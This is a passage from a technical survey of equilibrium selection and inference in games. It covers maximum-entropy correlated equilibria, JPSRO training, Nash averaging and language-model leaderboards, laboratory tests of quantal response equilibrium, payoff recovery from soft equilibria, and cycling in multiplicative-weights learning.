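| Lowest total payoff | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/3, 5/3 |
| Maximum entropy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2, 2 |

The uniform distribution has the most entropy of any distribution over the four outcomes, and it satisfies every condition, so maximizing entropy selects it. It is also the mixed Nash equilibrium, which the drivers can play without a referee. All the multipliers are zero even though both drivers are indifferent about obeying, so Chicken is a counterexample to Ortiz and colleagues' claim that a multiplier is positive if and only if the player is indifferent.

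### Finding the multipliers

The multipliers are the non-negative numbers that minimise log Z(λ). This function is convex, and its minimum equals the largest entropy that a correlated equilibrium can have. Its slope with respect to λᵢ(x, b) is minus the player's regret, which is the expected gain from playing b whenever the recommendation is x. Ortiz and colleagues give an algorithm based on this:

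1. Compute P from the current multipliers.
2. For each multiplier, split the regret into R⁺, the expected gains from joint actions where switching helps, and R⁻, the expected losses from those where it hurts.
3. Add log(R⁺/R⁻)/(2K) to the multiplier, and set it to zero if the result is negative. The constant K must be at least the sum of the absolute gains and losses at any joint action.
4. Repeat until the multipliers stop changing.

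A second version replaces the logarithm with (R⁺ − R⁻)/(R⁺ + R⁻). To prove convergence, Ortiz and colleagues find an upper bound on the ratio of the new Z to the old one and choose the step that minimizes this bound. Z therefore never rises, and it stops falling only at the minimum.

A traffic-light game from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the algorithm. Two drivers at a junction can each go or wait. A driver receives 1 for getting through, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. With these payoffs, each driver goes with probability 1/11 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

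If the multipliers start at zero, all four outcomes are equally likely and a driver told to go would rather wait. With K = 20, the multiplier for switching from going to waiting rises from 0 to 0.058, 0.085 and 0.098 in the first three updates and eventually reaches 0.110. Over the same updates, the crash probability falls from 25% to 9.2%, 5.4% and 4.2%, and it ends at 3.3%. In the final distribution, exactly one driver gets through 67% of the time and both wait 30% of the time, compared with 83% in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

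Ortiz and colleagues also describe the algorithm as a negotiation. Each player proposes a joint distribution based on its own payoffs and multipliers, and an arbiter multiplies the proposals together and rescales the result. The players never have to reveal their payoffs. Ordinary learning may not reach the same equilibrium as this special procedure. No-regret learning is a common family of methods whose average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but in the researchers' preliminary experiments, play didn't seem to settle on any particular one.

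### Prediction against payoff

The argument for maximum entropy is strongest for an outside observer who knows only that the players are in some correlated equilibrium. By the log-loss theorem described earlier, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss. In Chicken, a forecaster who assigns probability 1/4 to each outcome has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, whichever equilibrium the drivers use. A forecaster who predicts the equilibrium with the highest total payoff has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, if the forecast is right, but an infinite loss if the drivers ever crash.

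Players have less reason to choose this equilibrium. Both drivers in Chicken would prefer a payoff of 8/3 to one of 2, and if they can hire a referee, they can agree on the better equilibrium. An observer who knows they have done so would add that information as a constraint under Jaynes's principle. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that players may want to be hard to predict. They prove that no player can make its own action harder to guess from the others' actions by moving to another correlated equilibrium with the same joint distribution over the others' actions. This matters if unpredictability protects the players, but it doesn't help drivers who want to cross a junction.

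At the traffic lights, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each driver an average payoff of zero. Because the multiplier is positive, a driver told to go is indifferent between going and waiting, and waiting always earns zero. Tossing a fair coin to decide who goes would give each driver an average of 0.5. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) criticises maximum-entropy selection because it ignores payoffs beyond the equilibrium conditions and tends to pick low-payoff equilibria in which some player is only just willing to obey.

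One remedy is to loosen or tighten the equilibrium conditions by changing ε, the most a driver may gain by disobeying. When ε is 2.25, the most random solution is uniform. When ε is negative, each driver must lose something by disobeying, and at the smallest feasible value, −0.5, the only solution is the coin toss. Another remedy is to keep the equilibrium conditions and add the players' payoffs to the objective with a chosen weight.

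Doubling one player's payoffs doesn't change the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, because the equilibrium conditions stay the same and entropy ignores payoff sizes. The same doubling can change the soft equilibrium and the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. However, duplicating an action can change the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the original game of Chicken, this equilibrium gives each driver 2, with a 25% chance of a crash. If the row driver can swerve left or right with the same result, the row driver gets about 2.04, the column driver gets about 2.34, and the chance of a crash falls to 17%.

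### Games that unfold over time

Ziebart and colleagues extended the selector to Markov games, in which the players' joint action affects the next state. A player deciding whether to disobey a recommendation now has to consider its payoffs over the rest of the game. Those payoffs depend on how everyone acts later, so each equilibrium condition multiplies the probability of an action now by the probabilities of later actions. These probabilities are all unknown, so the conditions are no longer linear.

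The conditions become linear again if the probability of each complete sequence of joint actions, given the sequence of states, is a separate unknown. But with two states, eight joint actions and ten steps, there are (2 × 8)¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, unknowns. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by working backwards. Let Uᵢ(s, a) be player i's expected payoff from joint action a in state s, including later rewards, and let E(s, a) be the expected entropy of later play.

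1. At the last step, set each Uᵢ to the player's reward and E to zero.
2. In each state, find the distribution π over joint actions that maximises H(π) + Σ π(a) E(s, a), subject to the correlated-equilibrium conditions for the payoffs Uᵢ.
3. Record the value of the state for each player, Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(a) Uᵢ(s, a), and its entropy value, W(s) = H(π) + Σ π(a) E(s, a).
4. Move one step earlier. Set Uᵢ(s, a) to the reward plus γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vᵢ(s′), and E(s, a) to γ Σ P(s′|s, a) W(s′).
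5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 back to the start.

In step 2, later play is already settled, so the payoffs are fixed numbers and the conditions are linear. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with E(s, a) added to the exponent. Unlike in the soft Bellman recursion, entropy is kept separate from the payoffs and is used only to choose among equilibria.

The result is the maximum-causal-entropy correlated equilibrium. By definition, play from every state onwards, including states the players never reach, must be the most random equilibrium of the remaining game. Without this requirement, less random play later could sometimes loosen the conditions on earlier play and allow more total entropy, and the backward method would miss such solutions.

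Ziebart and colleagues tested the predictions on random games with two states, two actions per player and ten steps. They generated 100 games with three players and 100 with four. For each game they computed the maximum-causal-entropy equilibrium and six others. One of the six had the highest total payoff, two favoured a particular player, two punished a particular player, and one maximised the first player's lead over the second. They then used each equilibrium to predict the first joint action under each of the others.

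| | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy, average loss in bits | 1.97 | 3.48 |
| Six other equilibria, average losses in bits | 2.52–2.83 | 4.18–5.93 |
| Uniform guess, loss in bits | 3 | 4 |

These losses make the other equilibria look better than they are because they exclude joint actions that a forecast had ruled out by giving them zero probability. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff ruled out 15% of the actions that occurred in the three-player games and 18% in the four-player games. The maximum-entropy forecast ruled out none. In the four-player games, it was the only one of the seven forecasts that beat a uniform guess on average.

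An equilibrium can still predict better than maximum entropy if its objective is similar to that of the equilibrium being predicted. In the four-player games, one equilibrium maximised the first player's lead over the second. The equilibrium that punished the second player predicted it with a loss of 3.17 bits, compared with 3.48 for maximum entropy. All the behaviour in this test came from computed equilibria, so the results are little evidence of how well the method predicts people or learning programs.

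### Recommendations that arrive during play

For games such as poker, where players see only part of what has happened, *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (Dudík and Gordon, 2009) selects the most random extensive-form correlated equilibrium. In this type of equilibrium, a moderator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it applies to, and stops advising a player who disobeys.

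A moderator can make cooperation possible by choosing when to reveal its recommendations. In one game, a student decides whether to study and then answers yes or no to an interviewer's question, and the employer decides whether to hire the student. A student who gets the job earns 4 after studying and 5 without studying, but the employer gains only by hiring a student who studied. If the student learns the whole plan in advance, no correlated equilibrium includes studying or hiring. Suppose instead that the moderator picks an answer at random and reveals it only to a student who has studied, and the employer hires only on that answer. A student who skips studying then has to guess and earns 2.5 on average, less than the 4 from studying.

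Dudík and Gordon's algorithm repeatedly finds the deviation with the largest regret and changes that deviation's multiplier. It estimates the regrets from random samples because there are so many possible combinations of plans, more than 10¹⁶⁸ in a three-player poker game with eight cards. The algorithm handled this game and others with up to 400 players.

In the job game, the result depends heavily on an optional weight on payoffs. With entropy alone, the share of the time that the student studied and got the job ranged from 26% to 36% across ten runs. These runs should have had the same solution, so the variation comes from sampling and from stopping at an approximate answer. With a weight of 1 on each player's payoff, the student always studied and the employer always hired.

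### Selecting an equilibrium during training

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a method that trains a growing population of policies for each player. It plays the policies against each other, solves the resulting payoff table and trains new policies that do well against the solution. The 2021 work by Marris and colleagues introduced a joint version, JPSRO, for games with any number of players and any mix of shared and conflicting interests:

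1. Estimate each player's average payoff for every combination of policies found so far.
2. Select one correlated equilibrium of this table.
3. For each policy that a player might be told to use, train a best response to what the others are likely to do given that recommendation.
4. Add the new policies and repeat until no best response gains anything.

If the selected equilibrium isn't an equilibrium of the full game, some player can gain by switching to a best response that the table doesn't contain. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must stop at a correlated equilibrium, although it can take exponentially long. This guarantee holds for any way of selecting the equilibrium in step 2, but the selection determines which policies JPSRO discovers and which equilibrium it reaches.

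Marris and colleagues found Shannon entropy slow to maximise in large tables, so they used Gini impurity, 1 − Σ P(a)². Like entropy, it is largest for the uniform distribution and selects a unique correlated equilibrium, but maximising it is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve quickly. It can also give some joint actions zero probability without difficulty. In the traffic lights example, the Gini solution is almost the same as the entropy one, with a crash probability of 3.3% and both drivers waiting 31% of the time.

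They also tested a simpler version with coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to obey before seeing its recommendation. This version needs only one best response per player. It converged in three-player Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and reached the highest possible total payoff in a negotiation game and in a trading game where standard PSRO methods got stuck. Gini selection did well in every game tested. Selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff also worked, but ties had to be broken at random to keep training from stalling. The games were small enough to compute best responses exactly, so the results don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

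Solving a new payoff table in every round is slow, and in 2022 Marris and colleagues trained neural networks to compute the solutions. Their neural equilibrium solver takes a payoff table as input and outputs the multipliers, which determine the joint distribution. The training loss is the function that the multipliers should minimise, an extended version of log Z(λ), so the network can learn from random games without solved examples. A unique target also helps, because the network would have no clear output to learn if a game had several acceptable answers.

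The network solved 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, while a conventional solver took about 0.05 seconds for one. For games with eight actions per player, its distributions differed from the exact maximum-entropy solution by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same network was less accurate on games of other sizes. With 16 actions per player, it still found coarse correlated equilibria, but they were about 0.11 from the maximum-entropy one. With four actions per player, its output violated the equilibrium conditions more than the uniform distribution did.

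### Ranking agents with Nash averaging

Researchers often rank agents by their average score, or by Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings. Both can mislead if the test set contains many copies of the same opponent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed Nash averaging to correct for this. It defines a game in which two players each choose an agent, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent beats the other. An agent's rating is its expected payoff against the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium of this game.

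The game is zero-sum, so any mixture of a player's Nash equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and each can be paired with any of the other player's. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof from these two properties that only one equilibrium has maximum entropy.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). All three have an average score of 0. Adding a second copy of C to the test set lowers A's average to −1.15 and raises B's to 1.15, although no agent has changed. The maximum-entropy equilibrium splits C's probability of one third evenly between its two copies, and every agent keeps a rating of 0.

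Nash averaging can fail to be invariant to copies when the equilibrium isn't unique, although Balduzzi and colleagues state that it is always invariant. Suppose A and B tie, and D loses to A by 1 and to B by 3 in log-odds. The maximum-entropy equilibrium puts a weight of one half on each of A and B, so D's rating is −2. If B is listed twice, A and the two copies of B get a third each, and D's rating falls to −2.33. Exact ties are uncommon in noisy results, but the entropy criterion only matters when there is more than one equilibrium, as there is here.

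Ratings can also jump when results change slightly. If A beats B by 1.5, B beats C by 1.5, and A and C tie, all three are rated 0. If A then gains even the slightest edge over C, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to about −1.5. Balduzzi and colleagues note that softened responses are more stable but lose the invariance to copies.

They applied the idea to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. One imaginary player chose agents, and the other chose the games that were hardest for them. The human tied for first place with the best programs, which suggested that the usual averages favoured games suited to programs. In any such equilibrium, however, all agents chosen with positive probability tie. Their solver also finds a Nash equilibrium that is not necessarily the maximum-entropy one.

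### Ranking language models

On public leaderboards, users compare two language models on prompts they choose themselves, so popular prompts can dominate the ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp et al., 2025) treats such a comparison as a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king's payoff is higher when a judge prefers its model's answer, and the prompt player's is higher when the answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel gets the lowest payoff if it chooses the same model as the king, to stop the two from making the same choice.

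This game isn't zero-sum, so Nash averaging doesn't apply directly. Liu and colleagues select either a coarse correlated equilibrium or the Nash equilibrium at the end of the principal branch described in the previous section. With ordinary entropy, both selections depend on how many copies of a prompt the list contains. They therefore replace it with affinity entropy, which accounts for how similar two actions are. For an action A and two exact copies of B, one version of it equals

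1 − x² − (y₁ + y₂)²,

where x is the probability of A and y₁ and y₂ are those of the copies. Its maximum gives A a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/2 for the two copies together. Without similar actions, the formula is the Gini impurity. The distribution that maximises it then replaces the uniform one as the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini's Elo ranking had fallen sharply after 250 additions, but it stayed first under both equilibrium methods even after 500 additions. When the same methods used Shannon entropy, their rankings changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and the researchers warn against treating the rankings as an objective comparison of models. Their evidence for robustness is stronger because it compares rankings from the same judge before and after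 the additions. The exact guarantee is limited to identical prompts, though near-copies changed the rankings only gradually.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses an equilibrium without using entropy. It rates each action by what a player would gain by always taking it while the others follow a coarse correlated equilibrium, a gain that is never positive. To choose the equilibrium, the method makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the gains that cannot go lower, and repeats with the rest. Each round is a linear program. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings, and adding a copy of an action never changes those ratings. At the traffic lights, the method selects the coin toss, which gives waiting a rating of −0.5 and going a rating of −5.

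## Do people play soft equilibria, and can payoffs be inferred from their play?

The logit equilibrium began as a model of how people play, so laboratory experiments can test it. A researcher who pays the participants knows the payoffs, at least in money, and only has to estimate the temperature. An observer who trusts the model can also infer unknown payoffs from play.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

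In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit equilibrium to several published experiments. In one of them, by Jack Ochs, people played a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player wins 4 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second. The column player wins 1 whenever the choices differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses each action half the time, because it has to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player chooses the first action one time in five.

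In a soft equilibrium, the row player favours the action with the larger prize. If it chose that action less than half the time, the column player would mostly choose its own first action, and the row player would then earn more from its own first action than from its second.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted one temperature for both players to each block of periods. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced their estimates with the Gambit software. Payoffs are in 1982 US cents. The row player's prizes are 1.11 and 0.28, and the column player's prize is 1.11. The table shows how often each player chose the first action.

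| Periods | Row, observed | Row, fitted | Column, observed | Column, fitted | Fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | 0 |

In the first three blocks, both players chose the first action more often than in the Nash equilibrium, as the model predicts. The model fits the row player's choices poorly at first and very closely by the third block.

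The data don't support reading the zero temperature in the last block as a sign that people had learned to play the Nash equilibrium. Both players chose their second action more often, although their first would have earned them more given how their opponents were playing. Turocy also estimated the temperature by comparing choices with the payoffs that people faced against their opponents' actual frequencies. By that method, the best fit for the block's four periods is uniformly random play, which corresponds to the highest possible temperature instead of the lowest.

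Even when the model is true, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the temperature. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays each from a soft equilibrium with λ = 1/τ = 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates of λ averaged 1.5 but ranged from 0 to 5.2.

### Do larger stakes mean less noise?

Since the logit equilibrium depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, larger stakes should bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium if the temperature stays the same. At the temperature fitted to Ochs's first block, if every prize were quadrupled, the row player should choose the first action 57% of the time instead of 62%, and the column player 23% instead of 38%.

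McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this prediction in 2000 by varying payoff sizes in similar games, and found little support for it. According to *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), the logit equilibrium failed to fit those data when both players had to share one temperature, so McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let each player have its own.

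Other evidence is mixed on whether one distribution of errors holds when payoffs change. Haile and colleagues mention a study of the traveller's dilemma in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. In a study of auctions, a formal test rejected a fixed distribution. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices became no less variable as stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred. They find this plausible, because someone who would rarely make a 25-cent error when playing for pennies might often make one when playing for hundreds of dollars. If errors grow in proportion to the stakes, a temperature estimated at low stakes is too low for high stakes.

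### Can the model fail?

Choosing a new temperature for each experiment makes a good fit easier to get. By 2004 the fits were impressive enough for Camerer, Ho and Chong to recommend that QRE replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues examined how informative such fits are and proved that if the researcher is free to choose the distribution of the private shocks, a QRE can match any behaviour in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. This holds even if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution.

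An earlier example used unequal shocks to make a player choose the worse of two actions 90% of the time. Shocks with the same distribution can do this too if they are correlated. Suppose the actions are worth 1 and 2, and the shocks come from a random point on a circle 20 units around, labelled from −10 to 10. The better action's shock is the label at that point, and the worse action's shock is the label two units further on. Both shocks are uniform between −10 and 10, so both average zero. The worse action's shock is higher by 2, which outweighs the payoff gap of 1, unless the two units cross the place where 10 meets −10. This happens 10% of the time, so the player takes the worse action 90% of the time.

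The equilibrium condition does not by itself rule out any behaviour in a game. The opponents' observed frequencies fix the expected payoff of each action, so the researcher can choose shocks to fit each player's behaviour separately.

The theorem doesn't apply to the usual logit model, whose shocks are independent and have one common scale. How much that model rules out depends on the game. In a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has one action that gets almost no probability unless the temperature is high. The other two actions can split the rest in nearly any proportion that gives the Nash action at least half. That split is the only number left to match, and the temperature is fitted to match it, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model.

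### Keeping only the ranking of actions

Goeree and colleagues responded by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In their regular QRE, each player's response to its expected payoffs satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority means that every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity means that the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Responsiveness means that raising one action's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
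- Monotonicity means that an action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

These axioms can rule out most outcomes of a game without fixing a formula or a temperature. One example is matching pennies with wins and losses of 1, except that the row player wins 9 when it plays Up and the column player plays Left. Up is better for the row player if the column player chooses Left more than one time in six. Left is better for the column player if the row player chooses Up less than half the time. By monotonicity, the row player must choose Up at least half the time, and the column player must choose Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. This region covers a sixth of all possible pairs of policies.

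Raising the prize of 9 must also make the row player choose Up more often, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Several groups have found this increase in experiments. Ochs's game has the same structure, and its first three blocks fall in the permitted region, but the last falls outside it because the row player chose the first action less than half the time.

Private shocks don't guarantee monotonicity, so it is a substantive assumption about people. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variance is 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the others. The player takes the worst action about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

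*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, a later version of the idea by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, drops the response function. It requires only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, so it predicts a set of policies instead of a single one. This addresses the complaint that QRE requires an arbitrary formula, and behaviour outside the set is evidence against the theory.

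### Tests across several games

Haile and colleagues preferred to compare behaviour across games, assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) derives a statistical test from this assumption, known as invariance. The test works for any distribution of shocks.

Let uₘ be the list of a player's expected payoffs in game m, and πₘ its choice probabilities. For any series of games that returns to its starting point, a QRE must satisfy

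Σ (uₘ₊₁ − uₘ)·πₘ ≤ 0.

This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. To see why it holds, let φ(u) be the expected value of the best action once the shocks are included. In the logit case, φ is the log-sum-exp, up to a constant. The function is convex and its slopes are the choice probabilities, so φ(uₘ₊₁) is at least φ(uₘ) + (uₘ₊₁ − uₘ)·πₘ. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels every φ and leaves the condition. With two actions, it means a player never chooses an action less often when its payoff advantage grows.

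Melo and colleagues applied the test to a laboratory experiment with several versions of matching pennies. They rejected QRE in the pooled data, but when they tested participants individually, they could not reject it for more than half of them. They take this as a sign that people differ a great deal. Differences in temperature alone would not explain the pooled rejection, because the test's condition is linear in the choice probabilities. If every participant satisfies it at the same expected payoffs, their average does too.

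A rejection could also occur for reasons other than a failure of QRE. The test assumes that the researcher knows how people value money, and its main version treats them as risk-neutral. It also assumes that the shocks are invariant and that the data come from a single equilibrium.

In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) estimated both the value of money and the distribution of errors from the data. Fifty people in each role of a matching pennies game played 200 rounds each. One prize for each player varied between rounds, while the other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16.

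The test rejected softened responses for 70% of participants under the conventional assumptions and for 30% with the flexible model. The data strongly rejected the logit formula itself, because very small and very large errors were more common than it allows, and moderate ones were less common. People also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen, which violates monotonicity when the two actions are nearly equal in value.

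Simulations suggest that wrong assumptions about players' errors can produce many false rejections. Hoelzemann and colleagues generated samples of 2,000 rounds from a true QRE and tested them at the 5% level. When the errors were asymmetric, a test that assumed a logit rejected QRE every time, while the flexible test rejected it about 7% of the time. The flexible test could still detect other behaviour, rejecting QRE at least 98% of the time in samples of the same size from players who reasoned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

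The remaining rejections could come from concern for the other player, attitudes to risk that expected utility doesn't capture, or wrong beliefs about the opponent. Choices alone don't separate these explanations. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, therefore asked participants what they expected their opponents to do, which let them study how people respond to their beliefs separately from how accurate those beliefs are. The beliefs were biased, and in different ways for the two roles, although everyone saw and played the same games. These biases contradict QRE's assumption that beliefs about the opponents' frequencies are correct.

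### Predicting play without knowing the payoffs

Outside the laboratory, payoffs are often unknown. Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Andrew Bagnell posed the inverse equilibrium problem in 2011, extending maximum-entropy reward inference from one decision maker to several. Their method assumes that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights w, but it doesn't assume a softmax.

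For a deviation such as switching to the motorway whenever one would have taken the back road, let R be the average change in the features. The player's regret is then w·R. One can compute R for every deviation from observed play without knowing w. The method considers only predictions in which each deviation's R is a weighted average of the observed R vectors. For every possible w, each regret in the prediction is then the same weighted average of observed regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In particular, if the observed players were in a correlated equilibrium, the prediction is one too, whatever their payoffs were.

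Many joint distributions usually meet this requirement, and the method picks the one with the most entropy. As in the forecasting games described earlier, this choice minimises the worst-case log loss.

Waugh and his co-authors tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, for 16,384 possible outcomes. It predicted the drivers' behaviour better than logistic regression when data was limited and when the game changed, such as when a road was added. The drivers' behaviour came from a computed equilibrium, so the test provides little evidence about real commuters. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* that the method was mainly meant to predict behaviour, not to recover rewards.

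In 2019 Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon extended adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the classifier-based method described earlier, to several agents, with one classifier for each. They modelled the demonstrators with a softened equilibrium in which each agent responds to the others' actions, so their behaviour can be correlated. The method works with neural networks and simulated environments, but it doesn't establish which rewards can be inferred from the data.

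### Recovering payoffs from a soft equilibrium

Liao and colleagues answer that question for two-player zero-sum games, assuming that the players are in the soft equilibrium and that the observer knows the temperature. Let Q(a, b) be the row player's payoff, and μ and ν the two policies. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives, for each row action a other than the first,

Σ (Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)) ν(b) = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)),

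with the sum over the column player's actions b. The column player's policy gives similar equations. Once the policies are known, all these equations are linear in the payoffs.

When the two players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn unknown payoffs, so the same behaviour fits many payoff matrices. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. The weights θ are unique if and only if d of the equations are independent, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

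The two-action zero-sum game from the section on soft equilibria provides an example. Adding 1 to all its payoffs changes neither player's policy and gives payoffs of 3 and 2 when the players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose an observer knows about the zeros but not the other two payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂. At τ = 1, the row player chooses its first action 48.9% of the time and the column player 39.1%. The equations are

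0.391 θ₁ − 0.609 θ₂ = log(0.489/0.511),
0.489 θ₁ − 0.511 θ₂ = −log(0.391/0.609),

and their solution is 3 and 2, apart from rounding. In the Nash equilibrium, where both players choose the first action 40% of the time, both equations would reduce to 0.4 θ₁ = 0.6 θ₂. The observer would learn the ratio of the payoffs but not their size. At a known positive temperature, the players' departures from the Nash equilibrium reveal the size.

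The observer estimates the policies by counting actions and solves the equations by least squares. Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated payoff matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N observations and grows with the square of the number of actions. Rare actions make the estimate less accurate, because a small error in a small frequency changes its logarithm a lot. If there are too few independent equations to determine the weights, the method returns a set that contains all weights up to a given size that are consistent with the data.

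### Payoffs and temperature can't be separated

If the observer in the example wrongly assumes τ = 2, the right-hand sides double and the payoffs come out as 6 and 4. Each set of payoffs, combined with its own τ, predicts exactly the same behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) explains that careful players in a game with low stakes can't be distinguished from careless players in one with high stakes. More data from the same game doesn't help, because only the ratio θ/τ affects the policies.

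Their blind method estimates both the payoff vector θ and the temperature τ by assuming that the length of θ is known. It finds θ/τ by least squares. It then divides the known length by the length of this estimate to get τ, and multiplies the estimate by τ to get θ. If the known length is 1, the example gives payoffs of 0.83 and 0.55 and a temperature of 0.28. The solution is unique if the equations determine θ/τ and play isn't uniform.

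Virk and colleagues simulated games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations. The average error in θ was 0.12 for the blind method and 0.14 for a method given the true temperature. It rose to 0.50 when the assumed temperature was 1 and to 1.04 when it was 4. These larger errors arise mostly because halving or doubling the temperature also halves or doubles the estimate of θ. Since the true θ had length 1, that alone produces errors of 0.5 and 1.

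The blind method still requires outside knowledge, but of the size of the payoffs instead of the temperature. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimates of τ and θ are both wrong by the same factor. This error doesn't change the estimated relative importance of the features, which may be enough to describe what players care about. Laboratory researchers avoid the problem because they set the prizes, so they can express a fitted temperature in cents.

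Both groups extend their methods to Markov games. In each state, the same equations apply to the action values, which include later rewards and entropy. After estimating these values, the observer subtracts the expected value of the next state to obtain the immediate reward. Behaviour again doesn't reveal the weight of a combination of features that can raise the value of every action in a state equally, so the features have to exclude such combinations. In simulations with eight states and five actions per player, Virk and colleagues found that the error in the rewards fell roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Having to estimate the transition probabilities made almost no difference.

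These simulated players followed the logit equilibrium exactly, but the people in Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment did not. Ochs's data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an observer knows the row player's smaller prize, how often both players chose each action, and McKelvey and Palfrey's fitted temperature, but not the larger prize, which was four times the smaller one. Solving the row player's softmax equation for the larger prize gives 2.3 times the smaller prize in the first block, and 3.3, 3.9 and 2.5 times in the next three. The first estimate is more than 40% too low, even though McKelvey and Palfrey used the true payoffs to fit the temperature.

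## Why does learning settle on a soft equilibrium when it circles a Nash equilibrium?

Programs that learn a game often play against copies of themselves and shift towards whatever currently earns more. These steps lead to the best policy in a Markov decision process with exact values. But in a zero-sum game, each player's improvement changes what is best for the other, so both can keep adjusting forever without reaching the equilibrium.

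### Spiralling outwards in matching pennies

Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two players use it in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. The first player wins when the coins match and shows heads with probability p. The second wins when they differ and shows heads with probability q. Heads earns 4q − 2 more than tails for the first player and 4p − 2 less than tails for the second.

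The rule is simplest in log-odds, x = log(p/(1 − p)) and y = log(q/(1 − q)), which are both zero at the equilibrium. Each step gives

x_new = x + η(4q − 2) and y_new = y − η(4p − 2).

Close to the equilibrium, 4q − 2 is almost equal to y and 4p − 2 to x. Squaring and adding the two equations then gives

x_new² + y_new² ≈ (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The players circle the equilibrium, and every step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, this factor is 1.005, and a full circle of about 63 steps leaves the players 37% further away.

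As the step size shrinks to zero, the spiral becomes a closed loop. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Each player maximises its total past payoff minus a convex penalty, such as negative entropy. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The entropy in these rules doesn't stop the cycling, because its weight is fixed while the sum of past payoffs can keep growing.

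Finite steps push the players away from the Nash equilibrium they circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) show in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the KL divergence from this equilibrium never shrinks, even if the players reduce their step sizes over time. Cheung proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that, for any positive threshold, at least one action has a probability below it at every step from some point on. When the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small, at least two actions' probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and rise again infinitely often.

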